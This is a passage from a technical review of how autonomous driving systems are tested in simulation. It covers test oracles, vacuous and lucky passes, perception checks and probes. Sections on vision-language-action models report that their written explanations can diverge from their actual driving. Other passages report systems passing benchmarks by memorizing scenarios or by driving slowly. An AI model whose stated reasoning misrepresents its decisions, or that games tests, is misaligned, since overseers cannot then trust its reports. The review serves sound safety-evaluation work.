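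One test passed in simulation with a robustness value of 3.35 m, but in one of its three track runs the car came so close to the dummy that the value was −0.56 m. The researchers had already labelled the test marginal because tests with similar settings had failed. They could not have identified the risk from the simulated value alone, since it was higher than the 2.95 m of a test they had labelled safe. A robustness value is more informative when the tester also has the values of tests with similar settings.

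The track runs also exposed a fault in the measure. The run in which the car hit the dummy scored −0.44 m, but a run in which it missed scored worse, at −0.92 m. The measure used distance from the car's centre, and because the car was longer than it was wide, a pedestrian beside the door could be nearer to the centre than one touching the front bumper. *ScenicRules*, which shares an author with the 2020 study, has separate rules for clearance and collisions, and scores a collision with a pedestrian by the kinetic energy involved.

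### Vacuous passes and invalid runs

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If the hazard never occurs, the pedestrian formula is true at every moment and the run passes whatever the car does, which is called a vacuous pass.

Suppose a simulator makes a pedestrian step out at a fixed time, when the car should be 25 m away and travelling at 12 m/s. The pedestrian walks as in the earlier example and leaves the car's path after 2.3 s. If the car was delayed by 3 s at a junction, it is 61 m away when the pedestrian steps out and still 33 m away when they leave its path. The hazard condition requires a distance of less than 30 m, so it is never true.

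The robustness value doesn't reveal the problem. Under the convention for yes/no conditions, this run scores plus infinity, the best possible value. If the engineer replaces the yes/no condition with a distance, the value becomes finite, but it measures how far the car was from meeting the hazard condition, not its braking.

Computer scientists have long faced this problem when checking hardware and software designs. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), researchers published an efficient way to detect vacuous passes in 2001, and commercial verification tools now routinely check for them. Hand-written checks usually don't.

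For a simple "if hazard, then brake" rule, the remedy is to check a second formula, F h, which is true if the hazard occurs at least once. The oracle can then label the run invalid if the hazard never occurs, and otherwise pass or fail it based on the car's braking.

The invalid verdict should apply only to the rule in question, because a car that never met the pedestrian may still have run a red light. Testers also need to look at why runs are invalid. A careful ADS might slow down for a pedestrian on the pavement and never come within 30 m while they cross, which is good driving but provides no evidence about emergency braking.

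Vacuous passes can be very common. In *STADA*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) split each driving rule into a precondition, which describes the situation, and a postcondition, which describes the correct behaviour. They tested two driving systems against nine preconditions, one of them a relaxed version of another. When they placed vehicles at random in about 80 simulations, each system encountered only two of the nine situations. An oracle without a vacuity check would have reported that the systems obeyed the other seven rules in every run.

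Using ten times as many vehicles raised the number of preconditions met to four. STADA, which generates starting positions and routes from the formula itself, met seven. One of the two it missed required two vehicles to reach a junction in the same simulation step, which lasts a twentieth of a second. When the researchers allowed slightly different arrival times, STADA produced the situation. The other required the car to overtake using the oncoming lane. Neither system had learned to do this, and a system that never overtakes will pass every rule about how to overtake.

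### Safe distances and traffic laws

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of rules for reasonable driving, contains a requirement that suits this kind of checking. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the safe distance behind another car by imagining the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone should expect. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, at the gentlest rate the rules allow. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

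d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car must then brake at b₁ or more, and the front car brakes at b₂ or less. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 5 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 441/10 = 44.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 400/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29.4 m.

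A gap below this distance isn't automatically a violation, since another car may have just cut in. But if the gap stays unsafe for longer than the response time, the rear car must brake at b₁ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. An oracle can check this with the operators above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to the rule.

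The proof doesn't determine the parameters. If the front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the safe distance in the example falls to 21 m, so a 25 m gap that was unsafe under the earlier assumption becomes safe. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be about 54 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the parameter values.

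Engineers can also turn much of traffic law into formulas. The language that Saha and colleagues use can express 110 of the 114 requirements in Virginia's traffic regulations that apply to a driving system. It uses a relative of STL that counts steps in the log instead of seconds. Under one of its rules, a car that starts a safe distance behind a bicycle and later gets in front of it must keep a safe distance until it has passed.

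The oracle needs more than coordinates to check such a rule. Li and colleagues note that junction priority rules depend on map semantics, for example which lane has to give way, and that simulator interfaces such as CARLA's often don't provide this information. Engineers have to add it before they can evaluate the formula.

### Conflicts between rules

If a car crosses a solid line to avoid a child, it violates one formula to satisfy another. Engineers can write an exception for every such case, but ranking the rules in a rulebook is a more general solution.

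Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed rulebooks, which are sets of ranked rules, at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule assigns an outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and higher the more severe the violation. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less.

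In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop in time to avoid an obstacle, but it can cross a double line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car should cross. If a vehicle is coming the other way in that lane, both choices lead to a collision. For this case, Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank the rule against collisions that are the car's fault above the rule against those that aren't, so the car should stay in its lane and hit the obstacle.

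A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, and then it may not determine which of two outcomes is better. This gives developers freedom where the regulator has no preference, but an oracle may need a clear ranking of the outcomes.

Chang and colleagues turn the ranking into a score. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it violates. In an example with four rules, the weights are 8 for collisions, 4 for the next rule and 1 for each of the two lowest, which rank equally. Violating all three lower rules gives an error value of 6, which is less than the 8 for a collision alone, so a run with a collision always scores worse than one without.

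Chang and colleagues tested their rulebook against human judgements about which of two drives was better. It matched the majority judgement about 81% of the time, nearly as often as a typical individual did (about 84%). But small changes in the formulas altered the results. When the rule about staying on the correct side of the road checked only the centre of the car instead of its whole body, the rulebook's ranking of the two drives changed in 69 comparisons.

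A rulebook can show that crossing the line was better than hitting the child, but it doesn't provide a pass mark. To fail a car for crossing the line, the oracle also has to establish that a better option was available.

### Valid tests and valid oracles

A correct formula can still produce misleading verdicts if the test is badly chosen. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that a test method needs a property to check, an oracle, a measure of how much of the system's behaviour the tests cover, and a score. The method must also be reproducible, meaning that two sets of tests with the same coverage give roughly the same score.

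*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes two ways a verdict can be invalid. A false rejection occurs when a test is impossible for the car to pass. The paper cites a manual analysis that found the other vehicles responsible for 151 of 192 accidents generated by the testing tool AV-Fuzzer. A false acceptance occurs when a car can pass without responding to anything.

The paper illustrates false acceptance with a car that joins a main road at constant speed and ignores an approaching vehicle. If both travel at the same speed and the danger zone extends 5 m either side of the merge point, they collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. Suppose the car starts 60 m from the merge point and the test places the other vehicle at random between 20 m and 100 m away. They collide only if the other vehicle starts between 50 m and 70 m away, so the car passes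 the test 75% of the time.

These passes aren't necessarily vacuous, because another vehicle is approaching on the main road. Li and colleagues call such scenarios irrelevant because the car can satisfy the formula without changing its initial speed. They recommend using only tests that a car will fail if it keeps its initial speed. But a car that slows down at every junction could still pass these tests without detecting the other vehicle.

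Testers also want to draw conclusions beyond the tests they have run. If a car merges safely into a small gap, it seems reasonable to assume that it can merge into a larger one. Li and colleagues call a driving system rational if this assumption holds, and they tested eight systems for this. All four systems based on end-to-end AI sometimes passed a hard case but failed an easier one. In the types of scenario where this happened, it happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases. Of the four systems built from separate modules, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change cases.

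Irrelevant details also affected driving decisions. The AI system LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point. With a second car 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car did not make the original merge less safe. For systems like these, passing the hardest test does not justify skipping the easier ones.

### Formulas and perception

The formulas in this section depend only on the positions and movements of road users, so they have the same weakness as the limit on braking delay. If the ADS in the table's run had missed the pedestrian but braked just as hard at the same moment for a traffic light, the run would still pass with a robustness value of 0.2, and any other formula over these signals would also give the same result in both cases.

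Failures of the same formula can also have different causes. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, two runs of one test violated the distance formula by 0.44 m and 0.26 m. The researchers replayed the car's internal data and concluded that it had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second in the first run and had planned badly in the second. They looked for causes only in the unsafe runs, so their results don't show whether the car also missed the dummy in some of the runs it passed.

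*ScenicRules* includes a rule called "VRU acknowledgment", where VRU stands for vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. If the car is approaching such a person too fast and will soon be too close, it must slow down sufficiently. Despite its name, the rule's formula contains only distance, speed and acceleration, so a car that slows down sufficiently for any other reason also passes.

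Censi and colleagues leave out internal states because they want to specify what anyone can measure from outside the car. This lets the same rulebook apply to cars with different software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from driving decisions. A planner can keep a safe distance from every detected vehicle while the car drives towards one that its sensors missed.

Temporal logic can express requirements on perception. If the log has a signal s that is true when the pedestrian is in the ADS's object model, the formula G( h → F[0, 0.2] s ) requires detection within 0.2 s of any moment when the hazard is present (h). Getting that signal is difficult because it requires access to the ADS's internals.

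## Finding out whether the vehicle perceived the hazard

A simulator's log contains the ground truth but not the ADS's own list of detected objects, which exists only inside the developer's software. A tester has to record data inside that software to find out whether the ADS detected a pedestrian.

Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that CARLA leaves many internal variables out of its logs by default. For example, it can't place a pedestrian where another road user is already standing, and it doesn't record how many pedestrians it placed. An oracle that takes positions from the scenario file instead of the running simulation could therefore fail the ADS for not detecting a pedestrian who never appeared.

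### Where a tester can look

In an ADS made of separate modules, a tester can collect data at three main points.

| Access point | What it reveals | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each sensor's processing | Which sensor detected the pedestrian, and when | Whether the detection reached the planner |
| Object list given to the planner | What the planner had to work with | Whether the planner used it |
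| Steering, throttle and brake commands | What the ADS did | Why it did so |

The commands are the easiest to record, but the object list is more useful. According to Transport Systems Catapult, a tester who has the list can assess the sensor processing fairly easily. The organisation proposed doing this on a test track, where the car would follow a fixed route past known targets such as cyclists, replica animals and temporary speed-limit signs. Separate equipment would record each target's actual position. The proposal tests the planner separately, in simulation, so it can miss faults that arise only when the sensor processing and the planner work together.

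Recording each sensor's output helps to explain a miss. If the lidar processing detected the pedestrian but the object list doesn't include them, the fault is probably in the step that combines the sensors' outputs.

The Catapult report gives several reasons why developers may refuse access to anything except the commands. An object list exposes the internal state of commercially valuable software, and a supplier who hands over a working copy of a program risks having it reverse-engineered. The sensors, their processing and the planner may come from different companies, all of which have to agree. Some suppliers also build a sensor and its processing into one device, so it is hard to insert simulated data between them. A standard interface would make access easier, but some people in the industry told the Catapult that defining one was pointless because the technology was changing so fast.

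Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, proposed building "observability points" into the architecture to help ensure that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason". They were concerned with machine learning systems, whose design is implicit in the training data, so a reviewer can't simply read it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, added that a credible safety argument would probably have to show that a vehicle passed each type of test through safe operation and not by chance. They left open whether that would require a full explanation of how the AI makes decisions.

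### A check for timely detection

With access to the object list, a tester can automate the check:

1. At each step, record the true position and type of every object in the simulator, and the ADS's object list, both with timestamps.
2. Pair each simulator record with the object list that the ADS produced from it.
3. Match the objects in each pair. The pedestrian counts as detected if the ADS lists an object of the right type close enough to their true position.
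4. Find the first stable detection, which is the start of the first unbroken series of detections of a chosen length.
5. Calculate the latest useful detection time, the last moment at which the ADS could detect the pedestrian and still stop.
6. Compare the two times.

In the pedestrian example, the car travels at 12 m/s and needs 18 m to stop, including the distance it covers in the half second before it brakes. The pedestrian steps out D metres ahead, so after t seconds the car is D − 12t metres away. It can still stop if D − 12t is at least 18, so it must detect the pedestrian within (D − 18)/12 seconds of the step-out. At D = 24 m, this is 0.5 s. If D is less than 18 m, the car can't stop in time even if it detects the pedestrian at the moment of the step-out.

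Suppose D is 24 m and the ADS produces ten object lists a second. The pedestrian is in the lists at 0.2 s and 0.4 s, and then in every list from 0.6 s onwards. If a single detection is enough, the ADS met the deadline with 0.3 s to spare. If the tester requires three in a row, the first stable detection was at 0.6 s, which is 0.1 s too late.

Suppose the planner also ignores isolated detections, so the car starts braking at 1.1 s, when it is 10.8 m from the pedestrian. The pedestrian leaves the car's path at about 2.3 s, when the car is 0.6 m away and still moving at 4.6 m/s. An oracle that checks only for collisions passes this run. The detection check marks it as late, because the car would have hit a pedestrian who stopped halfway across.

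The deadline depends on the car's speed. If the car slows down before the pedestrian appears, it needs less room to stop and the ADS has longer to detect them. The starting point also depends on what the sensors can detect. A pedestrian who waits in plain view may be in the object list before stepping out, in which case the check only has to confirm that the ADS keeps tracking them.

A detection can meet the deadline and still be slow. In run B from the earlier comparison, the pedestrian stepped out 40 m ahead and the ADS took 1.5 s to detect them. The deadline was 1.8 s, so run B passes this check too. A tester who wants to catch slow detection needs a separate limit on the delay.

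### Flickering, wrong labels and wrong positions

In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) compared object lists with ground truth in this way to test Apollo 7.0, released in December 2021. Fuzzing is an automated search that makes random changes to a test and keeps the promising ones. Their program added, removed, moved or turned obstacles, then ran each new scene for five seconds. In some searches, the program kept changes that activated new parts of Apollo's neural networks. In another, it kept changes that made Apollo miss more obstacles.

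The program matched objects of the same type by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance between true and detected positions. This can still pair a pedestrian with a false detection far away, so step 3 above also needs a maximum distance.

In half of the 300 scenes, Apollo missed at least 40% of obstacles on average with camera and lidar combined. The researchers also measured the share of frames in which each obstacle was in the list. The median was 0.8 for cars but only 0.3 for pedestrians. These figures don't describe Apollo's ordinary driving, let alone that of current systems, because the researchers were searching for weak spots and their simulator couldn't supply Apollo's radar data.

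Most of the missed obstacles had no visible consequence. Across 1,200 scenes, Pham and colleagues identified 11 that led to a bad outcome such as a collision, although they ran only selected scenes for longer than five seconds. An oracle that checked only outcomes would have given little evidence of a problem with Apollo's perception.

In one of the collisions, Apollo's detection of the pedestrian flickered, covering only 45% of frames in the four seconds before impact. During a gap in detection, Apollo planned a new path as if nobody were there. Detection became continuous about half a second before the collision, which was too late. A check that recorded only the first detection would have counted the pedestrian as detected in time. Even a stable detection can end, so the check should start again if the ADS loses the pedestrian for more than a few frames.

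Wrong labels are harder to score. If objects are matched by type, a pedestrian that the ADS labels as a car counts as missed, although a planner would probably brake for either. But the label can affect where the ADS predicts the object will go next, since a pedestrian, unlike a car, can step sideways. The Catapult report suggested penalizing a miss more heavily than a wrong label or position.

The seriousness of a position error depends on where the car is going. An error of half a metre may be harmless if the pedestrian is in the middle of the car's path, but dangerous if it places a pedestrian who is inside the path just outside it. The size of the ADS's reaction is also a poor guide to the danger. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a car that makes a large detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, and another that hits a real cone because a perception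 error led it to make only a slight detour.

Collecting the data can also disturb the test. Pham and colleagues read the object lists from Apollo's internal messages without interfering with the software. But recording which artificial neurons were active took so much computing time that, at normal speed, Apollo would have dropped sensor frames and produced wrong detections, so they had to slow the simulator to a fifth of real time.

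### Probes for end-to-end systems

An end-to-end system uses a neural network to turn sensor readings directly into a planned path, so it may have no object list. Anything it has detected may exist only as activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, and none of these is labeled "pedestrian".

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains to read a fact from the activations, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead. The tester runs many scenes with and without a pedestrian, records the activations and trains the probe on some of the scenes. If the probe is also right about the remaining scenes, the activations contain information about the pedestrian. The probe's answer at each step could then replace the object list in the detection check.

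If most of the pedestrians in the chosen scenes stand near zebra crossings, the probe may learn to recognise crossings instead of pedestrians. Testers can prevent this by using pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the pedestrian is there. A probe can also fail because the network stores the information in a form that a small classifier can't read, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the ADS missed the pedestrian.

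Even a reliable probe can't show that the system used the information. A powerful enough classifier could find the pedestrian in the raw camera image before the ADS had processed anything, and later layers may not use the information the probe detects. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-1.5. A probe could identify almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present, but the planned path often ran into it.

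Using a probe also requires deeper access than reading an object list, because the tester needs the network's activations. The tester probably has to train a new probe whenever the developer retrains the network.

### Written reasoning

Some end-to-end systems, called vision-language-action models, produce a path along with a written explanation such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". The explanation is much easier to check than activations, but it is another output of the network and may not give the real reason the car slowed.

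*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes some designs that generate the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. The explanation can then match the driving without influencing it.

Researchers can test whether the text influences the path by changing the text and checking whether the path changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) applied this method to a language model answering multiple-choice questions, and several studies in 2026 applied it to driving.

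Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested three models in CARLA, first comparing each model's text with its driving. Close to a crossing pedestrian, ORION's text agreed with its planned change of speed 92% of the time, compared with 47% for Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5 tended to slow to a crawl early, while its text continued to call for slowing down.

Replacing the text gave very different results. The researchers took an explanation from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it throughout another drive. This shortened ORION's planned path by 0.44 m on average, measured three seconds ahead. But the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. The effect evidently didn't depend on the text's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and driving agree because both respond to the same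 images.

The meaning of the text did matter for Alpamayo-1.5. When the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian on an empty road, the car covered 14.9 m less than usual in 5.9 s. When they put a real pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It always stopped when they left its text alone. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

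These results point to a trade-off. Text that influences the driving can help explain why the car braked, but a mistake in it can cause a crash. Such mistakes are harmless if the text has no influence, but then it can't explain what the car did.

Other studies found a weaker effect in Alpamayo-1.5. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and found that they had no measurable influence on the model's path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to isolate the effect of changes in meaning. Rewriting the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path about 19% as far as blanking out the cameras did.

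Part of the disagreement probably comes from the images. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real driving, so CARLA's graphics are unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to make it rely more on text, and they treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. The apparent size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. In single-step tests, the false pedestrian text shortened the path by only 0.35 m at two seconds, while the 14.9 m difference built up over a whole drive. An influence that looks small in one planned path can therefore still have serious consequences.

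The evidence on ORION is more consistent. Manalu and colleagues found that reversing its stated decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

They also compared unedited text with the path that went with it. When AutoVLA's text called for moving left or right, its path ended on that side in 66 of 74 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5 because it uses only the side on which the path ends, and on a bend the curve of the road could outweigh a small nudge within the lane.

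The text is more useful as evidence that a model detected something. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had named, and the model's new text no longer mentioned it. But mentions aren't always reliable. Nguyen and colleagues found that when a pedestrian was in the lane, at least half the time ORION's text included things that weren't there.

If a model's output doesn't mention a hazard, that is only weak evidence that the model failed to detect it. ORION's output mentioned a pedestrian in the vehicle's lane only 25% of the time at 10–20 m, but always within 10 m. The Alpamayo models' output mentioned a stopped car in the next lane less often as the car became irrelevant to their route. A check that required a mention at every step would penalise these models for leaving out an irrelevant car.

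Developers are trying to connect a model's written reasoning more closely to its driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually decides. In their human evaluation of a current driving model, better reasoning didn't consistently go with better paths. Their training method improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing alignment method and by 18% over training on path errors alone.

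*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead monitors, while the car is driving, whether the text and the path agree. This can catch a car whose text calls for braking while its planned path doesn't slow down. But as ORION shows, agreement isn't enough to establish why a car braked.

### Designs that are safe by other means

An internal check can fail a safe vehicle if the vehicle is safe for a reason the check doesn't cover. The Catapult report argued that anyone validating a complete system should treat it as a black box and look only at what it does. If a bug in one part always cancels out a bug in another, the system is acceptable, although a later update could stop the bugs from cancelling out.

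Koopman (2018) described a more deliberate example in a presentation at a NASA workshop. A complex "doer" drives the vehicle, while a simpler "checker" triggers a safety response if the vehicle leaves a region engineers have defined as safe. The checker is entirely responsible for safety, so the doer doesn't have to meet the same standard. Suppose the doer misses a pedestrian, but the checker detects them with its own sensor and brakes. A test that looks for the pedestrian only in the doer's object list would fail the car, even though it worked as its engineers intended.

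The tester can avoid this by applying the check to the part responsible for safety. The check can also give credit for cautious driving. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, a car travelling at 12 m/s can't stop in time, however quickly the ADS detects them. At 5 m/s the car needs only 4.6 m to stop, so the ADS has about 1.1 s to detect them.

The argument about cancelling bugs is less convincing because it assumes that the bugs always cancel out. A tester who looks only at outcomes can't tell whether the bugs always cancel out or have just happened to so far.

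The objection is strongest if a late or missing detection automatically fails the run. A tester can instead base the verdict on the outcome and use the detection check to decide which passes count as evidence that the ADS can handle the hazard. If a car passes without detecting the hazard in time, the developer should have to explain what prevented the collision.

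## How a vehicle can pass without detecting the hazard

Koopman, Kane and Black discuss how a vehicle can pass a test by luck in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. If a vehicle avoids a pedestrian, the ADS may have detected the pedestrian and steered round them. But some planners choose their path partly at random, and the chosen path may have happened to miss the pedestrian. The vehicle may also have reacted to something unrelated and ended up on a safe path. A log of positions can look the same in all three cases.

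Koopman and colleagues were concerned about developers who can't drive enough real miles to show statistically whether a vehicle is safe. These developers depend on a limited number of chosen tests, so each pass has to reflect an ability rather than luck.

### Coincidental correctness

Software engineers use the term "coincidental correctness" for a similar problem, in which a program runs faulty code but still produces the right output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that should return the median of three numbers, x, y and z. One line returns y where it should return x. Given 2, 1 and 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2, and the test fails. Given 3, 3 and 5, it runs the same faulty line but returns the right answer because x and y are equal.

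A fault causes a visible failure only if the program reaches the faulty code, its internal state becomes wrong, and the wrong state changes the output. The equivalent in a driving test is that the hazard appears, the ADS fails to detect it, and the vehicle collides with it. The test produces a vacuous pass if the hazard never appears, and a lucky pass if the hazard appears and the ADS misses it but the vehicle doesn't collide with it.

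Abou Assi and colleagues added checks to Java programs with 395 real faults to detect when a program's internal state went wrong. About 38 times as many tests passed with a wrong internal state as failed. These passes were more common in tests that ran large parts of a program than in tests of small parts. One reason is that many calculations give the same output for different inputs, so a wrong value can disappear before the test checks the result. A driving simulation is an extreme case because the oracle reduces a whole drive to a pass or a fail. The ratio of 38 applies only to those Java programs and doesn't show how common lucky passes are in driving simulations.

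Coincidental correctness makes a program seem more reliable than it is, and the hidden fault can surface after an unrelated change to the code. It also makes the fault harder to find, because developers often look for lines that failing tests run and passing tests don't. In the median example, including the lucky test lowers a standard suspicion score for the faulty line from 1.0 to 0.83.

### A vehicle that sees nothing

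The pedestrian example shows how often a vehicle that detects nothing can avoid a collision by luck. The ego vehicle again travels at 12 m/s, but now it never brakes. The pedestrian enters its path after 1.0 s and leaves it after 2.33 s.

The front bumper reaches the pedestrian's line after D/12 seconds. The vehicle is 4.5 m long, so its rear clears the line after (D + 4.5)/12 seconds. There is a collision if the vehicle is on the line at any moment while the pedestrian is in the path, which requires

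D/12 < 2.33 and (D + 4.5)/12 > 1.0

The first condition gives D < 28 m, and the second gives D > 7.5 m. If D is 36 m, the blind vehicle arrives after 3.0 s, when the pedestrian is 1 m clear of its path. An oracle that checks only for collisions therefore passes the run.

The table compares the blind vehicle with one that detects the pedestrian immediately, starts braking after 0.5 s and stops within 18 m.

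| Distance D | Vehicle that detects the pedestrian | Blind vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.8 m | Passes in front of the pedestrian | Passes in front of the pedestrian |
| 6.8–7.5 m | Collides | Passes in front of the pedestrian |
| 7.5–18 m | Collides | Collides |
| 18–28 m | Stops in time | Collides |
| Above 28 m | Stops in time | Passes behind the pedestrian |

Detection prevents a collision only between 18 and 28 m. Just below 7.5 m, braking makes things worse because it keeps the rear of the vehicle in the pedestrian's path slightly longer.

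How often a test exposes the blind vehicle therefore depends on the range of D. If a tester spreads D evenly between 20 and 40 m, the blind vehicle collides when D is between 20 and 28 m and passes the other 60% of runs. If the range is 20 to 100 m, it passes 90%. Li and colleagues advise using only tests that a car fails at constant speed, which would exclude every distance above 28 m.

Stricter rules help only partly. If the oracle also fails any run in which time-to-collision drops below 1 s while the pedestrian is in the path, the blind vehicle fails at distances up to 40 m instead of 28 m. But at 20 m, this rule also fails the vehicle that detects the pedestrian immediately, as the earlier comparison of thresholds showed.

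### Slow driving and fortunate timing

A vehicle that always drives slowly is more likely to pass by luck. The blind vehicle collides over a range of distances whose width is 4.5 m plus the distance it covers during the 1.33 s that the pedestrian spends in its path. This range is 20.5 m wide at 12 m/s and 11.2 m wide at 5 m/s. At 5 m/s, the vehicle collides only if D is between 0.5 and 11.7 m, so it would pass every test with D between 20 and 40 m.

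Some benchmarks have encouraged slow driving. According to *SimLingo* (2025), the first CARLA Leaderboard had no penalty for low speed, so most systems drove very slowly, which made it much easier to react to other road users. Wang and colleagues note that the Bench2Drive protocol that is more lenient towards slow driving raises the driving score of the Hydra-NeXt system from 65.89 to 73.86.

Slow driving can prevent collisions. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic and tested several planners. In the hardest tests, a search found no manoeuvre that would avoid the hazard once it came into view. A simple planner that responded only to visible traffic hit the pedestrian in all of these tests. A more conservative version, which drove slower, hit the pedestrian in 11.6%, compared with 23.7% for a version that allowed for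 hidden road users.

The slower planner avoided the pedestrian in most runs, but Ma and colleagues counted only 6.1% of its runs as successes. A success also required, among other things, that the hazard was triggered and the car didn't arrive late. Without these conditions, many of the planner's runs would have looked like successful responses to the pedestrian.

Fortunate timing can also produce a pass. Ma and colleagues varied the time between a cyclist becoming visible and reaching a reference car. The planner PDM-Closed hit the cyclist in 59.1% of tests with 1 s of warning and in 5.5% with 3 s. LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often when it had more warning. In 29 situations, it hit the cyclist with 3 s of warning but not with 1 s.

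In those 29 situations, LatentDriver was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so in the 1 s tests it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. In the 3 s tests, its median peak braking was zero, as it would be for a blind vehicle. A tester who ran only the 1 s version would have recorded 29 passes. The comparison is imperfect because Ma and colleagues couldn't change the warning time without also changing how the cyclist moved.

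In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a driving system's camera input with stored data from earlier drives at the same place. The data could show the road layout and where traffic is usually dense, but not where any vehicle was at that moment. This system scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the original with cameras.

The system had two advantages. It drove more cautiously, especially where traffic was likely to be dense, and it received the car's initial speed and acceleration. These values often showed that the human driver in the recording had already started to brake, and a NAVSIM plan covers only the next 4 s.

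Bench2Drive was much harder for the model without cameras, because the routes are longer and each one starts with the car standing still. The model succeeded on 9.5% of them, compared with 30.5% with cameras. But it completed all five routes in which another car joins a motorway ahead, because it always slowed down before the merge.

### Other road users, familiar tests and harmless errors

Other road users can prevent a collision with a vehicle that hasn't detected them. If the simulated pedestrian sees the blind vehicle and waits at the edge of its path, the vehicle passes at every value of D. In NAVSIM's second version, where traffic reacts to the ego vehicle, the system scored 45.0 without cameras and 46.7 with them. Löwens and colleagues don't report how many collisions the other cars prevented, so it is unknown how much this kind of luck contributed.

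A system may also pass because it has learned the test, which Koopman and colleagues compare to cheating by memorizing the correct answers. Testers can vary the scenarios at random, but they have to vary everything relevant. Moving the pedestrian to a new starting position tests whether the planner has memorized a manoeuvre, but it probably won't reveal that the ADS recognizes only the few pedestrian models in the simulator.

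Löwens and colleagues checked whether the original camera system had memorized places. They removed Pittsburgh from its NAVSIM training data and two towns from its Bench2Drive training data, then tested it in those places. Its scores rose slightly, so memorized locations probably don't explain its results. But it could still have memorized types of situation, since these recur in other towns.

Finally, as explained in the previous section, a perception error such as a slightly wrong position can happen to do no harm, so the car passes despite it.

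### Testing familiar scenarios with one change

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how far driving systems depend on familiar details. CARLA benchmarks usually reuse the types of scenario the systems were trained on, so a success may come from memory. *Fail2Drive* contains 100 pairs of short routes, covering 17 classes of change. One route in each pair is a standard CARLA scenario or an ordinary drive. The other has the same location and traffic but one targeted change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian.

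The researchers ran seven learned systems with three random seeds each. All seven succeeded less often on the changed routes, and their success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the standard routes. TransFuser++, for example, succeeded on 78.5% of standard routes and 61.1% of changed ones. A hand-written program with access to the simulator's ground truth succeeded on 97.0% of standard routes and 95.3% of changed ones, so almost all the changed routes were solvable.

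The size of the fall depended on the type of change. The table covers the four systems that did best on standard routes and uses a score that combines driving score and success rate.

| Type of change | Example | Average fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The car must do something new | The whole road is blocked | 53.6% |
| The car must steer round something unfamiliar | A construction site has no warning sign | 33.6% |
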